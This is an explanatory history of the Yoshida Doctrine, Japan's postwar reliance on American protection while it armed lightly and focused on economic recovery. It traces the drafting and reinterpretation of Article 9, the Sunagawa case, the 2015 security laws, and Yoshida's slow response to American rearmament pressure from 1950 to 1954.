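# The Yoshida Doctrine: Japan's trade of military dependence on the United States for economic growth

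## What the bargain was, and Japan's position in 1945

The Yoshida Doctrine is the policy by which Japan, after its defeat in 1945, relied on the United States for its security, armed lightly and concentrated on economic growth. It is named after Yoshida Shigeru, prime minister in 1946–47 and again from 1948 to 1954 (Japanese names put the family name first). According to *The Yoshida Doctrine as a Myth* (Sugita 2016), the political scientist Kosaka Masataka defined the policy as ensuring Japan's security through an alliance with the United States, keeping only a low capacity for self-defense, and spending the resources saved on economic activity so that Japan could develop as a trading nation. Nishihara Masashi, a security specialist, coined the name in 1977, and historians still dispute whether the name fits.

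Japan could safely keep its forces small only if the United States honored its promise to defend it, and the arrangement would help the economy only if Japan put the savings into industry. In return, the United States got military bases in Japan and an industrial ally in the Cold War. Japan also gave up some independence, because relying on the United States for defense meant giving considerable weight to what it wanted.

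### Japan at the surrender

Japan had very little to bargain with in August 1945. According to Finn (1992), in *Winners in Peace*, about two million of its people had died in the war. Finn arrived that October as an American naval officer and spent three months with a team investigating war damage. Sixty-six of the larger cities, including Tokyo and Yokohama, were about half in ruins, and eight and a half million people were homeless. Japan had lost a quarter of its national wealth, some $26 billion worth of buildings, machines and equipment.

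Japan also lost half its territory, because the Allies had resolved to take away whatever it had seized by force, including Korea and Taiwan. The remaining 142,644 square miles were almost exactly what Japan had held when Commodore Perry's American warships arrived in 1853. Some 7 million Japanese soldiers and civilians were still overseas, mostly in China. As they came home, the population rose from about 72 million to nearly 80 million in 1950, even though many Koreans and Taiwanese left. Food, housing and work ran short in the big cities. Finn recalls that even in 1954, with most of the damage repaired, most Americans expected Japan to need huge amounts of foreign aid for years.

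### Who governed, and what they wanted

Authority over Japan passed to the Allies, and in practice to one American general, Douglas MacArthur. He was Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers (SCAP), an abbreviation also used for his headquarters. The Far Eastern Commission, an international body in Washington, was responsible for framing policy, and a second international body, the Allied Council in Tokyo, gave advice. Marshall Green, the State Department's Japan desk officer from 1947 to 1950, recalled in an oral history for the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST) that neither had any influence on MacArthur.

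MacArthur ruled through the Japanese government, though he came close to imposing direct rule. He had already signed three proclamations, one of which put all powers of government under his authority, when the foreign minister, Shigemitsu Mamoru, hurried to Yokohama on 3 September, the day after the formal surrender, and persuaded him to suspend them. From then on SCAP gave orders to the Japanese government, and Japanese officials carried them out. Finn notes that critics of the arrangement complain that it kept prewar bureaucrats in their posts, where they could dilute reforms they disliked. It also meant that Japan kept its own cabinet, foreign ministry and finance ministry throughout the occupation, and so had officials who could bargain with the United States.

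At first, the United States wanted a harmless Japan. *United States Initial Post-Defeat Policy Relating to Japan*, drafted by a committee of the State, War and Navy departments (SWNCC), begins its list of objectives with stripping Japan of its empire, followed by creating conditions to ensure that Japan would not again menace the peace. It then calls for a peaceful and responsible government in accordance with the will of the Japanese people. The usual shorthand for these aims is demilitarization and democratization.

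The first phase of the occupation lasted until about the end of 1947, according to *Occupation and Reconstruction of Japan, 1945–52*, by the State Department's Office of the Historian. SCAP dissolved the army and barred former officers from political leadership. The Allies put wartime leaders on trial. Tenant farmers got land, and MacArthur tried to break up the zaibatsu, the large business conglomerates. A new constitution, which Allied advisers more or less dictated, came into force in May 1947. Its Article 9 renounces war and bars "war potential".

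### The turn to recovery, 1947–48

By then the programme's aims were in conflict, as Makin (1948) explains in *Makin to Department of External Affairs*, a dispatch from Australia's ambassador in Washington. The United States had once wanted to hand over part of Japan's industrial plant as reparations, because that plant could serve another war. But Japan needed industry to pay its own way, and until it could, Congress would have to keep funding its subsistence. For months the American delegates to the Far Eastern Commission could not state a position on several policies that they had introduced themselves.

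The quarrel with the Soviet Union decided American policy toward Japan. As relations worsened, Makin reported, the Americans stopped asking how to guard against Japanese aggression and began to ask what part Japan could play against the Soviet Union. John Allison, who ran the State Department's Northeast Asian division, said Japan was a power vacuum that the Soviets would fill if the United States didn't. The State Department's historians also stress SCAP's fear that a weak economy would strengthen the Japanese communists, at a time when a communist victory in China looked increasingly likely.

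On 21 January 1948 the American delegate told the Far Eastern Commission that his government now regarded economic rehabilitation as the most important objective of the occupation. A few weeks later Secretary of State George Marshall sent George Kennan, head of his policy planning staff, to see MacArthur. Kennan wanted to end the reparations programme, the break-up of the big firms, and the "purge", the exclusion from public life of people whom SCAP held responsible for militarism. Green, who was with him in Japan, recalled the reasoning that occupations can deteriorate and that Japanese nationalism would overtake the Americans if they moved too slowly.

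Kennan's report grew into NSC 13/2, a National Security Council paper that President Truman approved on 9 October 1948 and the usual marker for the change of course. It made recovery the primary aim of American policy in Japan, "second only to US security interests", as quoted by Sugita. The National Diet Library's *Shift in Occupation Policy* lists recommendations including long-term American control of Okinawa, a larger naval base at Yokosuka, stronger Japanese police and a peace treaty without punitive terms. Former politicians and businessmen were to return to public life. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted some Japanese troops, but the Council made no commitment to rearmament, partly because it would have hurt the recovery.

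When Yoshida returned to office on 15 October 1948, six days after Truman's approval, American policy for the time being was therefore to keep Japan lightly armed and put its economic recovery first, two of Kosaka's three points.

MacArthur was slow to comply. In December the State Department's *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs* (Butterworth, 1948) reported that he had declined to relax the purge. MacArthur replied that Washington had written to him as American commander in the Far East, but he ran the purge as commander for the Allies and had no power to alter it in his American capacity. He added that much of the rest of what Washington wanted had long been in effect. Recovery went ahead anyway, and early in 1949 Truman sent the Detroit banker Joseph Dodge to balance Japan's budget.

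Historians often call the whole shift the "reverse course", a phrase that Finn traces to the Japanese press and says has no agreed meaning. According to a University of Pittsburgh account of the occupation, many writers think the new policies obstructed real democracy in Japan. MacArthur thought the reforms were virtually complete by 1948, which would leave little to reverse. He was right about the constitution, which survived intact, but less so about labour and the left. Evelyn Colbert, then a State Department analyst, told ADST of new laws to curb the unions and new restrictions on the Communist Party.

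### Yoshida and the parties

Yoshida had just turned seventy when he became prime minister again. He was a diplomat and the adopted son of a rich Yokohama merchant. In the 1920s he served in China, where he supported Japan's tough policies but fell out with the officers who used intrigue and assassination to pursue them. In 1936 the army vetoed his appointment as foreign minister. He went to London as ambassador instead, argued unsuccessfully against a pact with Nazi Germany, and retired in 1939.

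Yoshida opposed communism at least as strongly as he disliked the army. In February 1945 he helped Prince Konoe Fumimaro, a former prime minister, prepare a memorandum telling the emperor that the war was lost and that Japan should end it before a communist revolution became a serious threat. The military police arrested Yoshida in April and questioned him for forty-five days. They released him in late May, after an American firebombing had burned down the prison. Finn writes that the episode made him a lasting symbol of resistance to militarism, though Yoshida was never a pacifist. He also had a low opinion of American foreign policy. He once called the United States "basically not very dependable in diplomacy", though he later relied on an American promise for Japan's security.

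Yoshida became foreign minister in September 1945 and saw MacArthur some seventy-five times during the occupation, far more often than any other Japanese did. Hatoyama Ichiro's Liberal Party won the most seats in the April 1946 election, but SCAP purged Hatoyama just before he was to become prime minister. Yoshida, who did not belong to the party, took his place.

Under the 1947 constitution the Diet, Japan's two-chamber parliament, chooses the prime minister, so foreign policy depends on party politics. The conservatives were at first divided among several parties, including Yoshida's Liberals. Their opponents, the Socialists, came first in the election of April 1947 and led a coalition government until the following March. Yoshida refused to join it because he thought the Socialists' left wing was too close to the communists. He won a landslide in January 1949 with a group of former bureaucrats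 among his candidates. Two of them, Ikeda Hayato and Sato Eisaku, led the country in turn from 1960 to 1972 and continued his policy.

Hatoyama, no longer barred from office by the purge, pushed Yoshida out in December 1954. A year later the conservative parties merged as the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which held office without a break until 1993. The Socialists became the main opposition and opposed both the American alliance and rearmament. For most of his time in power, Yoshida had faced pressure from rivals on his right to build a proper army and from opponents on his left to have no army at all.

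### Entrapment and abandonment

A weak state with a strong ally has reason to fear both abandonment, in which the ally fails to honour its obligation, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a war over interests it doesn't share. Michael Mandelbaum introduced the pair of terms in 1981, and Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) explained how they are connected.

A state in an alliance risks being deserted by its ally and being drawn into its ally's wars, and no policy reduces both risks at once. A firm commitment gives the ally less reason to desert, but it closes off other alliances and may make the ally more intransigent towards its adversary, which makes war more likely. If the state keeps its commitment weak and ambiguous, it has more bargaining power over the ally and is less likely to end up fighting in the ally's war, but the ally has more reason to leave.

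Benson (2013) describes entrapment as a case of moral hazard in which a state with a guaranteed ally may bargain more aggressively, just as a well-insured motorist may drive less carefully.

A large army allied with the United States would have given the Americans more confidence in Japan, but it would also have made it harder for Japan to stay out of American wars in Asia. A small army lowered that risk but made the United States more likely to abandon Japan. American bases made abandonment less likely, because withdrawing troops already stationed there would be awkward, but those troops were also a target for America's enemies.

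Snyder adds that the weaker of such partners depends on the stronger directly, for its own defence, while the stronger may depend on the weaker only indirectly, because it has to keep the adversary from gaining control of it. Allison's remark about the vacuum plainly expresses this indirect dependence, which was most of what Japan had to bargain with.

It is less clear how well the theory applies to Japan. Snyder thought the dilemma was milder with two superpowers than with several great powers, but he had Europe in mind, and he warned in a note that alliances elsewhere had somewhat different dynamics. He also treated each state as a single rational actor and left out internal politics, which is a large omission for Japan, where the Socialists sat in the Diet and the constitution renounced war.

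### Seven areas of autonomy

A protected state can keep or lose the power to decide for itself in at least seven areas, including war, and it may have much of this power in one area and little in another. Japan's position under the occupation was a low point in each area, and its later position can be measured from there.

- Territory and jurisdiction: which land the state governs, and whose law applies to foreign troops on it. The United States had held Okinawa since June 1945, and its forces occupied the rest of the country.
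- Use of force: whether the state has an army, and who decides when it fights. SCAP had dissolved Japan's.
- Nuclear weapons: whether the state builds them, admits an ally's, or does without. In 1945 only the United States had any.
- Diplomacy: whom the state recognises and deals with. On Allied orders Japan gave up its diplomatic records in neutral countries, and it broke off relations with them.
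- Trade and industry: what the state makes, and with whom it trades. As late as 1948, as Makin reported, Japanese commercial representatives needed a decision of the Far Eastern Commission before they could travel abroad.
- Technology: what the state may develop, and what it may keep to itself. The same commission took up an Australian proposal on access to technical and scientific information in Japan, and the Americans held back until they had a way to stop the Soviet Union from using it for industrial espionage.
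- Domestic politics: who governs, and under what rules. SCAP removed Hatoyama and imposed a constitution, but it left the emperor on his throne and the civil service at its desks.

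## Article 9: its drafting and its changing interpretation, 1946–2015

The two paragraphs of Article 9 have limited Japan's use of force since the constitution took effect in 1947. In the first, "the Japanese people forever renounce war as a sovereign right of the nation", along with the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. Under the second, Japan will never maintain an army, a navy, an air force or any other "war potential". The second paragraph also denies the state the right of belligerency, meaning the legal powers of a country at war, such as occupying enemy land.

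Japan has never amended Article 9. An amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of the Diet and then a referendum, and according to the Library of Congress, the opposition parties that supported the text held more than a third of the seats. Governments therefore reinterpreted the article instead, usually on the advice of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, whose lawyers vet government bills.

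### From MacArthur's note to the final text

Washington had not asked for Article 9. According to the National Diet Library's *Renunciation of War*, the American guidelines on constitutional reform that reached MacArthur in January 1946 assumed that Japan would have armed forces and called for civilian control of them. Some members of the Japanese government's own constitutional committee, led by the minister Matsumoto Joji, wanted to delete every military provision from the old constitution, but the committee sided with those who expected Japan to have a "minimum necessary defense force" one day. On 1 February the newspaper *Mainichi* printed one of the committee's drafts, which left the emperor sovereign. MacArthur then decided that his own staff should write a constitution.

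MacArthur gave his staff a note with three requirements, which appears in full in the National Diet Library's *Three basic points stated by Supreme Commander to be "musts"*. The second required Japan to renounce war "even for preserving its own security", rely for its protection on "the higher ideals which are now stirring the world", and never have an army, navy or air force.

Gibney (1996), in *Six Days to Reinvent Japan*, describes how some twenty-five Americans, none of them a constitutional scholar, turned the note into a draft in about a week. Charles Kades, a New Deal lawyer and the deputy chief of MacArthur's Government Section, drafted the clause on war himself. He cut the words about Japan's own security because he thought it impractical to forbid a nation to defend itself. Terashima (2023), in *幣原喜重郎と戦争放棄条項* (a study of Shidehara and the war-renunciation clause), argues instead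 that the drafters cut the words as redundant, since "war as a sovereign right" already covered defensive war. Kades's account is better evidence of his own motive, though he gave it decades later. Terashima is right that the Japanese government of 1946 still understood the clause to rule out defensive war.

On 13 February Kades's chief, General Courtney Whitney, handed the draft to Yoshida, then foreign minister, and to Matsumoto. He told them that accepting it would make the emperor "practically unassailable", at a time when several Allies wanted to try him as a war criminal. In his last interview, *Framing Japan's Constitution* (Frost, 1996), Kades denied that the Americans had forced the draft on Japan but conceded that any military occupation is coercive. *Constitutional Reform in Japan* (Ishizuka, 2019) finds that during eight months of negotiation the Japanese could adapt the draft's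 wording but not its foundations.

A Diet subcommittee under Ashida Hitoshi, which met behind closed doors from 25 July to 20 August 1946, made two changes to the article. It added an opening about aspiring sincerely to peace, because the government's version read as though Japan was renouncing war reluctantly. It also put the words "In order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" in front of the ban on armed forces. This second change, which lawyers call the Ashida amendment, mattered later because it allowed the article to be read as permitting an army for defence. On that reading, the first paragraph renounces only aggression, because "settling international disputes" doesn't describe fighting off an invader. The "aim" is then to prevent aggression, and the second paragraph bans only forces meant for aggression.

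Terashima finds no sign in the subcommittee's minutes that its members intended this, but the Far Eastern Commission saw the possibility. The National Diet Library's *"Further Policies relating to a New Japanese Constitution" and Civilians' Clause* recounts that on 21 September the Chinese delegation warned that Japan might form an army under "pretexts such as self-defense". The Commission had already asked that all ministers be civilians, but the Japanese government had persuaded MacArthur's headquarters to drop the idea on the grounds that a country without an army had no soldiers to exclude. The Commission now insisted, and the House of Peers added the requirement to Article 66, coining a Japanese word for "civilian". Contrary to Marshall Green's recollection, the Commission did influence MacArthur in this case.

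### Whose idea it was

Shidehara Kijuro, prime minister before Yoshida, had been known for conciliation as foreign minister in the 1920s. On 24 January 1946, ten days before the note, he and MacArthur talked alone in English for about three hours. MacArthur later said that Shidehara had proposed renouncing war. Whitney, who claimed that MacArthur had told him about the conversation straight afterwards, wrote the same in 1957. Terashima adds that, according to the official chronicle of the emperor's reign, Shidehara told the emperor the next day that he and MacArthur had discussed keeping the throne and renouncing war. The historian Klaus Schlichtmann makes the strongest claim, saying in an interview with Downey in *Japan's Peacemaker* that the clause more or less followed Shidehara's own wording.

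Yoshida held that the idea for Article 9 was MacArthur's alone. *Who Is the Author of Article 9 of the Constitution of Japan?* recounts a further meeting on 21 February, when MacArthur urged Japan to take moral leadership by renouncing war and Shidehara objected that other countries might not go along. That objection would be odd if the idea had been Shidehara's. Finn concluded that it was "almost certainly MacArthur's".

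In *憲法九条幣原発案説の再否定と「平野文書」の検証*, Taneine (2024) disputes the claim that Shidehara proposed Article 9 by challenging the documents often used to support it. One is a memorandum by the politician Hirano Saburo, who claimed that Shidehara had told him the whole story in 1951. Hirano wrote it more than a decade later, at the request of an official who was looking for Japanese evidence, and never produced his original notes. Another account of the January meeting, the Hamuro memo, survives in two versions. Only the later version, which shows signs of alteration, has Shidehara offering to give up armed forces. Taneine also points out that in June 1950 Shidehara asked the American envoy John Foster Dulles to keep American troops in Japan permanently.

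*Article 9 of the Japanese Constitution as Reassurance by the Defeated State* attributes the renunciation of war to Shidehara and the ban on arms to the Americans. This division of credit fits the evidence best, since the chronicle's entry and the earlier Hamuro memo both mention war but not giving up arms. The ban on arms mattered more for Japan's later position, because Japan had already promised not to wage war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, which Nakano (2026) lists among the article's international roots.

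### How a country without war potential got an army

In June 1946 Prime Minister Yoshida gave the Diet a strict reading of Article 9. He said the article did not directly deny the right of self-defence, but its second paragraph left Japan with no armed forces and no right of belligerency, so Japan had given up defensive war as well. On 28 June the communist Nosaka Sanzo proposed that Japan renounce only wars of aggression. Yoshida replied that recognising a right to wage defensive war was harmful, because states had fought most recent wars in the name of self-defence.

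In 1950, after war broke out in Korea, Yoshida's government set up a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men, and in 1952 it turned the Reserve into a National Safety Force with artillery and tanks. It then had to explain why this force was not the "war potential" that Article 9 bans. In November 1952 the cabinet defined war potential as a force with the equipment and organisation to conduct a modern war, which made the Safety Force constitutional because it was too weak to fight such a war. The cabinet added that the American troops in Japan did not count, since Japan did not maintain them. The definition suited Yoshida, who was also citing Article 9 to resist American demands for a much larger army.

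The 1952 test became awkward in 1954, when Japan founded the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) with the express task of repelling an invasion. In December Hatoyama's new cabinet replaced the test. It argued that fighting off an attack was not a way of settling a dispute, so Japan could have a force of a size necessary and appropriate for its defence. Later governments changed the wording to "minimum necessary", which is still used, and defined war potential as anything beyond that minimum. Because the limit now depended on Japan's defensive needs rather than on what the force could do, the permitted minimum could rise as neighbours acquired better weapons, without any change in the law.

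The government's lawyers also set three conditions for using force: Japan had to face an imminent and unlawful attack, have no other means of stopping it, and use no more force than necessary.

The standard allowed more than its wording suggests. In 1956 Hatoyama's government told the Diet that the constitution could not require Japan to sit and await destruction, and that striking foreign missile bases was lawful if nothing else would stop the missiles. *Japan discussed acquisition of defensive nuclear weapons in 1958* (The Japan Times, 2013) reports that Kishi Nobusuke, prime minister from 1957 to 1960, believed the constitution did not prohibit "any kind of weapons". But later cabinets ruled out some weapons they considered useful only for destroying other countries, including intercontinental missiles, long-range bombers and attack aircraft carriers.

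The government has always held that the second paragraph of Article 9 bans war potential for any purpose, including defence, and that the SDF are too limited to count as war potential. Its case for the SDF therefore does not depend on the Ashida amendment.

### The Sunagawa case

In July 1957, people protesting the expansion of an American air base at Sunagawa, near Tokyo, entered its grounds, and prosecutors charged seven of them with trespass. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them on 30 March 1959. It held that Japan was maintaining war potential, in violation of Article 9, by allowing American forces to stay, so the law giving their bases special protection was invalid.

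Prosecutors bypassed the High Court and appealed to the Supreme Court, where on 16 December all fifteen judges voted to overturn the acquittal. They held that Article 9 had not taken away Japan's inherent right of self-defence and that Japan could take the measures necessary for its survival, including asking another country for protection. They interpreted "war potential" as forces under Japan's own command, which excluded American forces. They also held that the security treaty was so political that courts should leave it to the cabinet and the Diet unless it was obviously unconstitutional. The judges did not decide whether Japan could have forces of its own.

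In 2008 the researcher Niihara Shoji found cables about the case in the American archives. On the morning after the acquittal, Ambassador Douglas MacArthur II, the general's nephew, had urged the foreign minister to appeal directly to the Supreme Court. In April MacArthur reported that the chief justice, Tanaka Kotaro, had told him privately that judgment was at least several months away. In an embassy dispatch that surfaced in 2013, a senior American diplomat wrote that Tanaka hoped for a unanimous ruling because minority opinions might unsettle the public.

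These American accounts of the conversations show a presiding judge discussing a pending case with a government that had a direct interest in the outcome, but they do not prove that the embassy changed anyone's vote. Former defendants asked for a retrial in 2014, and the courts refused.

The judgment left later governments largely free to interpret Article 9 themselves. The Sapporo District Court did declare the SDF unconstitutional in 1973, in a suit over a missile site in a forest, but the High Court reversed the decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal without ruling on whether the SDF was constitutional.

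### The ban on defending others

The United Nations Charter recognises a right of collective self-defence, which allows a state to fight for another that is under attack. Hamasuna (2019), in *安保改定期における政府の集団的自衛権見解の形成過程*, argues that the Japanese government formed its view of this right during the revision of the security treaty at the end of the 1950s. Kishi told the Diet in 1960 that the core of the right was going abroad to defend another country, which the constitution forbade, but that lending bases was a different matter.

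In October 1972 the government gave its reasoning to a committee of the upper house, in three steps:

1. The preamble affirms a right to live in peace, and Article 13 protects life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness. Article 9 therefore can't forbid Japan to defend its own existence.
2. Japan may use force only when a foreign armed attack threatens to overturn those rights completely, and then only to the minimum extent necessary.
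3. Force is therefore lawful only against an attack on Japan. Defending another country is not.

In a written answer to the Diet in May 1981, the government restated that Japan, as a sovereign state, had the right of collective self-defence under international law, but that exercising it would exceed the minimum necessary to defend the country and so violate the constitution. Governments treated this as settled for the next thirty-three years.

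Prime Minister Abe Shinzo set out to change the government's interpretation of Article 9 as part of a wider effort to loosen limits on defence. In August 2013 he appointed Komatsu Ichiro, a diplomat who favoured the change, to head the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, breaking with its custom of promoting its head from within. An advisory panel urged Abe to adopt the Ashida reading, which would have lifted Article 9's limits on both individual and collective self-defence. Abe declined because it contradicted what earlier governments had said.

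His cabinet's decision of 1 July 2014 kept the first two steps of 1972 and replaced the third. Power in the region had shifted and weapons had improved, the cabinet argued, so that an attack on another country could now endanger Japan's own existence. Japan could use force on three conditions:

- Someone has attacked Japan, or has attacked a country in a close relationship with it, so that Japan's survival is threatened and there is a clear danger of its people's rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness being overturned.
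- Japan has no other appropriate means of repelling the attack and protecting its people.
- It uses only the minimum force necessary.

The second and third conditions were close to those of 1954. The new part was the attack on someone else.

### What the 2015 laws permit

The Diet turned the decision into law on 19 September 2015 by amending ten acts and passing one new one, and the laws took effect the following March. The cabinet can now declare a "survival-threatening situation" and order the SDF to fight in defence of another country, normally after the Diet approves. If a conflict could seriously affect Japan's security, the laws also let Japan supply foreign forces anywhere in the world, including with ammunition, as long as no combat is under way at the place of delivery. Earlier rules had also required that no combat be expected there. SDF members may now guard the weapons and ships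 of friendly forces in peacetime and rescue aid workers under attack during peacekeeping missions.

Suppose that an American destroyer is patrolling near Japan, a hostile state fires on it, and a Japanese warship is close enough to help.

| Circumstances | Under the 1981 rule | Under the 2015 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Japan is not under attack, and losing the destroyer would not endanger its survival | No force | No force, though Japan may be able to send supplies |
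| Japan is not under attack, but the destroyer is tracking missiles aimed at Japan and its loss would threaten the country's survival | No force | Force, if the cabinet finds all three conditions met |
| Japan is already under attack, and the destroyer is helping to defend it | Force, as part of Japan's own defence | The same |

The old rule left some room for interpretation, because government lawyers accepted that an attack on an American ship could sometimes be the start of an attack on Japan. Even so, it gave a Japanese prime minister legal grounds for refusing many American requests, which offered some protection against entrapment. Under the 2015 laws, a prime minister can still refuse, but in the table's second case he has to argue that Japan's survival is not at stake, possibly during an attack that is killing American sailors.

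### The constitutional scholars' case

On 4 June 2015, three professors of constitutional law told a commission of the lower house that the bills were unconstitutional. The LDP itself had chosen one of them, Hasebe Yasuo of Waseda University, as a witness. He said that the new position did not fit within the logic of the old one and that it undermined the stability of the law. In an *Asahi Shimbun* survey that summer, 104 of the 122 scholars who replied thought the bills unconstitutional, and only two were sure that they were not. Former heads of the Cabinet Legislation Bureau also objected. Critics argued that if Japan wanted to fight for other countries, it should formally amend the constitution and let the voters decide.

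The government replied that it had kept the 1972 principle and changed only its application, because the facts had changed. It noted that the second step of the 1972 argument referred to "a foreign armed attack" without specifying which country was attacked. It also relied on the Sunagawa case, in which the Supreme Court had approved measures necessary for Japan's survival without distinguishing individual from collective self-defence.

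The argument from Sunagawa is weak because the judges were deciding whether American troops could be in Japan, not whether Japanese troops could fight for the United States. Government lawyers who knew the judgment well later ruled out collective self-defence, in 1972 and 1981. The argument from changed facts is more serious, since a test based on necessity has to respond to circumstances. But the lawyers of 1972 presented their third step as what the constitution required, and nothing in it suggested that it depended on military conditions at the time.

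The government's supporters also pointed out that more than half of the scholars in the same *Asahi* survey thought the SDF themselves were, or might be, unconstitutional, yet by 2015 Japan had maintained them for sixty-one years.

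## Yoshida's resistance to American rearmament demands, 1950–1954

From 1950, American officials increasingly wanted Japan to rearm. Yoshida quickly agreed to provide bases but was slow to expand Japan's own forces. Much of the evidence is in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published collection of its papers. The collection is better evidence of what Yoshida's envoys told the Americans than of what he himself intended.

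### The offer of bases

In 1949 American officials disagreed over whether Japan should have an army. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted Japanese troops because the United States was short of men, Sugita writes. The CIA warned that such forces might not fight communism if Japan had strong economic reasons to come to terms with it. By December Secretary of State Dean Acheson had ruled out rearmament for the time being, and General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, grudgingly agreed that it wasn't yet feasible. When Acheson asked the Defense Department for its essential requirements, it said the United States should be the only power with troops and bases in Japan, and it did not list a Japanese army.

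MacArthur objected even to the bases, telling his political adviser, William Sebald, in April 1950 that 95 per cent of Japanese opposed them and that Washington should drop the idea unless Japan made a wholehearted request. Allison, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Northeast Asian Affairs*, thought it extremely unlikely that Yoshida would publicly invite the Americans to stay. Allison suggested keeping bases only in the Ryukyus, the island chain that includes Okinawa, and declaring a "Monroe Doctrine" for Japan, a public warning to other powers to keep out.

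On 2 May 1950, Yoshida's finance minister, Ikeda Hayato, privately told Joseph Dodge in Washington that Japan wanted a peace treaty as early as possible and expected that American troops would have to remain. If the United States hesitated to ask for this, he said, Japan would "try to find a way to offer" it. Acheson, Dulles and MacArthur read a summary of his remarks, and a senior State Department official noted that they were the Japanese government's first official statement on the subject.

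In public Yoshida said the opposite. The Press (1950), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that three weeks later he told journalists the United States would keep no bases after the treaty. In July he told the upper house that he opposed leasing bases to any foreign country. When Sebald asked what Yoshida really meant, the vice-minister of foreign affairs replied that no Japanese politician could say anything else in public. Yoshida privately told the head of the British mission that he intended to let the troops stay.

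The contradiction left American officials uncertain, and they had reason to worry about losing Japan's consent. In a talk with Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, in about May 1950, an American diplomat agreed that the Soviet Union could compete with the United States for Japan's favour. According to the State Department record, the diplomat reasoned that the Soviets were close enough to Japan not to need bases there.

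### The Police Reserve and NSC 60/1

MacArthur changed his mind about bases on 23 June 1950, two days before the Korean War began, and proposed that American forces be free to use the whole of Japan. The war then drew his occupation troops to Korea. In July he ordered the Japanese government to create the National Police Reserve and enlarge the coast guard. His headquarters maintained that the Reserve was distinct from the regular police, and his intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, planned to organise it as four armed divisions. Yoshida had no choice about the order, but it spared him a vote in the Diet on whether Japan should have such a force.

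Japan was vulnerable to attack. Poole's *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1998) describes MacArthur refusing in January 1951, "with some emotion", to take responsibility for leaving the country defenceless. Truman sent two National Guard divisions, which arrived in April. The shortage of American soldiers strengthened the case for rearming Japan. But the reinforcement showed Yoshida that the United States would defend Japan even though Japan had no army, which made any threat to withdraw protection less believable.

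On 8 September 1950 Truman approved NSC 60/1, the paper in which the State and Defense Departments settled their terms for a peace treaty with Japan. The treaty could not restrict Japan's right to defend itself or to possess the means of doing so, but the terms did not require Japan to rearm. The treaty also had to let the United States keep forces in Japan "wherever, for so long, and to such extent as it deems necessary".

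The United States used its bases in Japan for purposes that a Japanese army could not serve. A planning paper from after September 1951, in the State Department files, lists the missions of US forces in Japan, with support for American policy in the Far East first and the war in Korea second. A Japanese army limited to defending Japan could help with neither. Even the Defense Department, which was more eager for Japanese troops, wanted to control them. In October 1950, one of its working groups drafted a treaty under which Japan could raise forces only with American consent and only under a commander the United States chose.

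### Dulles in Tokyo, January–February 1951

John Foster Dulles, whom Truman had put in charge of the peace treaty, came to Tokyo in January 1951. According to Allison's *Memorandum of Conversation*, his task was to find out whether Japan would reliably commit itself to the "free world". Yoshida's aide Shirasu Jiro suggested that the United States use Japan's factories to supply the goods its allies would soon be short of, and said that nothing would tie Japan to the West more firmly.

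Dulles also wanted Japan to provide some soldiers. When he met Yoshida on 29 January, he said nobody expected a large contribution at first, but Japan should make "at least a token contribution" to collective security. Yoshida answered vaguely. Fearey's *Minutes—Dulles Mission Staff Meeting February 1* records that their second talk went better because it dealt with specific arrangements for stationing American troops. On 1 February Japan agreed in writing that those troops could stay and move freely around the country.

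The Americans then asked roughly how many ground troops Japan would raise in a first stage, and offered money and equipment. The Japanese asked how much they would provide. On 3 February, Japan submitted "Initial Steps for a Rearmament Program", which promised a new security force of 50,000 men, on land and at sea, in addition to the police and the Police Reserve.

This written promise contradicts the common view that Yoshida simply refused to rearm. Sugita concludes that the two sides had already agreed on rearmament in principle and were negotiating its terms.

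According to a March 1951 intelligence report later released by the CIA, Yoshida even accepted a rearmament plan by two former generals, though the report's claims are unverified. He specifically resisted building a large army quickly. Dulles accepted the modest figure because he mainly needed a commitment to show the American military.

### The arguments for delay

Yoshida's case for going slowly worked partly because many Americans already believed some of it. In December 1952, weeks before Dulles became secretary of state, Shirasu brought him a personal message from Yoshida. According to Dulles's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1952), Shirasu said that the occupation had taught the Japanese that having a military was wrong, that the constitution contained the same principle, and that the government could not build large forces until it had re-educated the public. This argument was hard to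 answer because Americans had done the teaching and drafted the constitution. It also set no date for rearmament. But Yoshida used public opinion selectively, since he had secretly offered bases that he believed he could not justify to the public.

The economic argument also relied on American policy, since Washington had put recovery first and Ikeda was enforcing Dodge's balanced budget. To pay for a big army, Japan would have had to raise taxes, cut other spending or run a deficit. The Finance Ministry also cited the balanced-budget rule against plans for a large arms industry. The argument weakened somewhat once American orders for the Korean War revived Japanese factories, and by 1953 Ikeda was asking for economic aid in return for more troops.

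Japan's neighbours remembered its last army and were wary of a new one. After leaving Tokyo in February 1951, Dulles found that the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand wanted American security treaties in return for supporting a lenient peace. General Lawton Collins, the army chief of staff, would have preferred a single Pacific pact, but, according to Poole, he accepted a treaty with Australia and New Zealand to win Australian support for a settlement that allowed Japan to rearm. Some American officers shared the neighbours' concern. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a conversation of February 1953 records that Admiral Arthur Radford, the Pacific commander, thought the US Army was pushing Japan too fast. He wanted Japanese forces to grow in step with those of Taiwan and South Korea, so that Japan would not dominate either.

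After Japan regained its independence in 1952, the risk of strengthening the left probably concerned American officials most, because Japanese voters could now choose a government that would end the alliance. The Psychological Strategy Board, which planned American propaganda, warned that Japanese support for the United States might change radically if Japan made a serious effort to rearm. State Department analysts thought Japan might drift into neutrality unless it had both security and prosperity. In 1953 the State Department cautioned its ambassador against pressing Yoshida's government too hard.

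### Rivals on the right and left

Hatoyama, free to return to politics from August 1951, wanted to amend Article 9 and rearm openly. Ashida, who had led the subcommittee that changed the article in 1946 and was briefly prime minister in 1948, thought it already permitted an army for self-defence. Yoshida kept such rivals out of the treaty negotiations. Ashida's party, the Democrats, complained to Dulles that Yoshida would not handle the treaty on a non-partisan basis. Fearey noted that Sebald attributed this partly to politics, since the Democrats had demanded three cabinet posts and Yoshida had refused.

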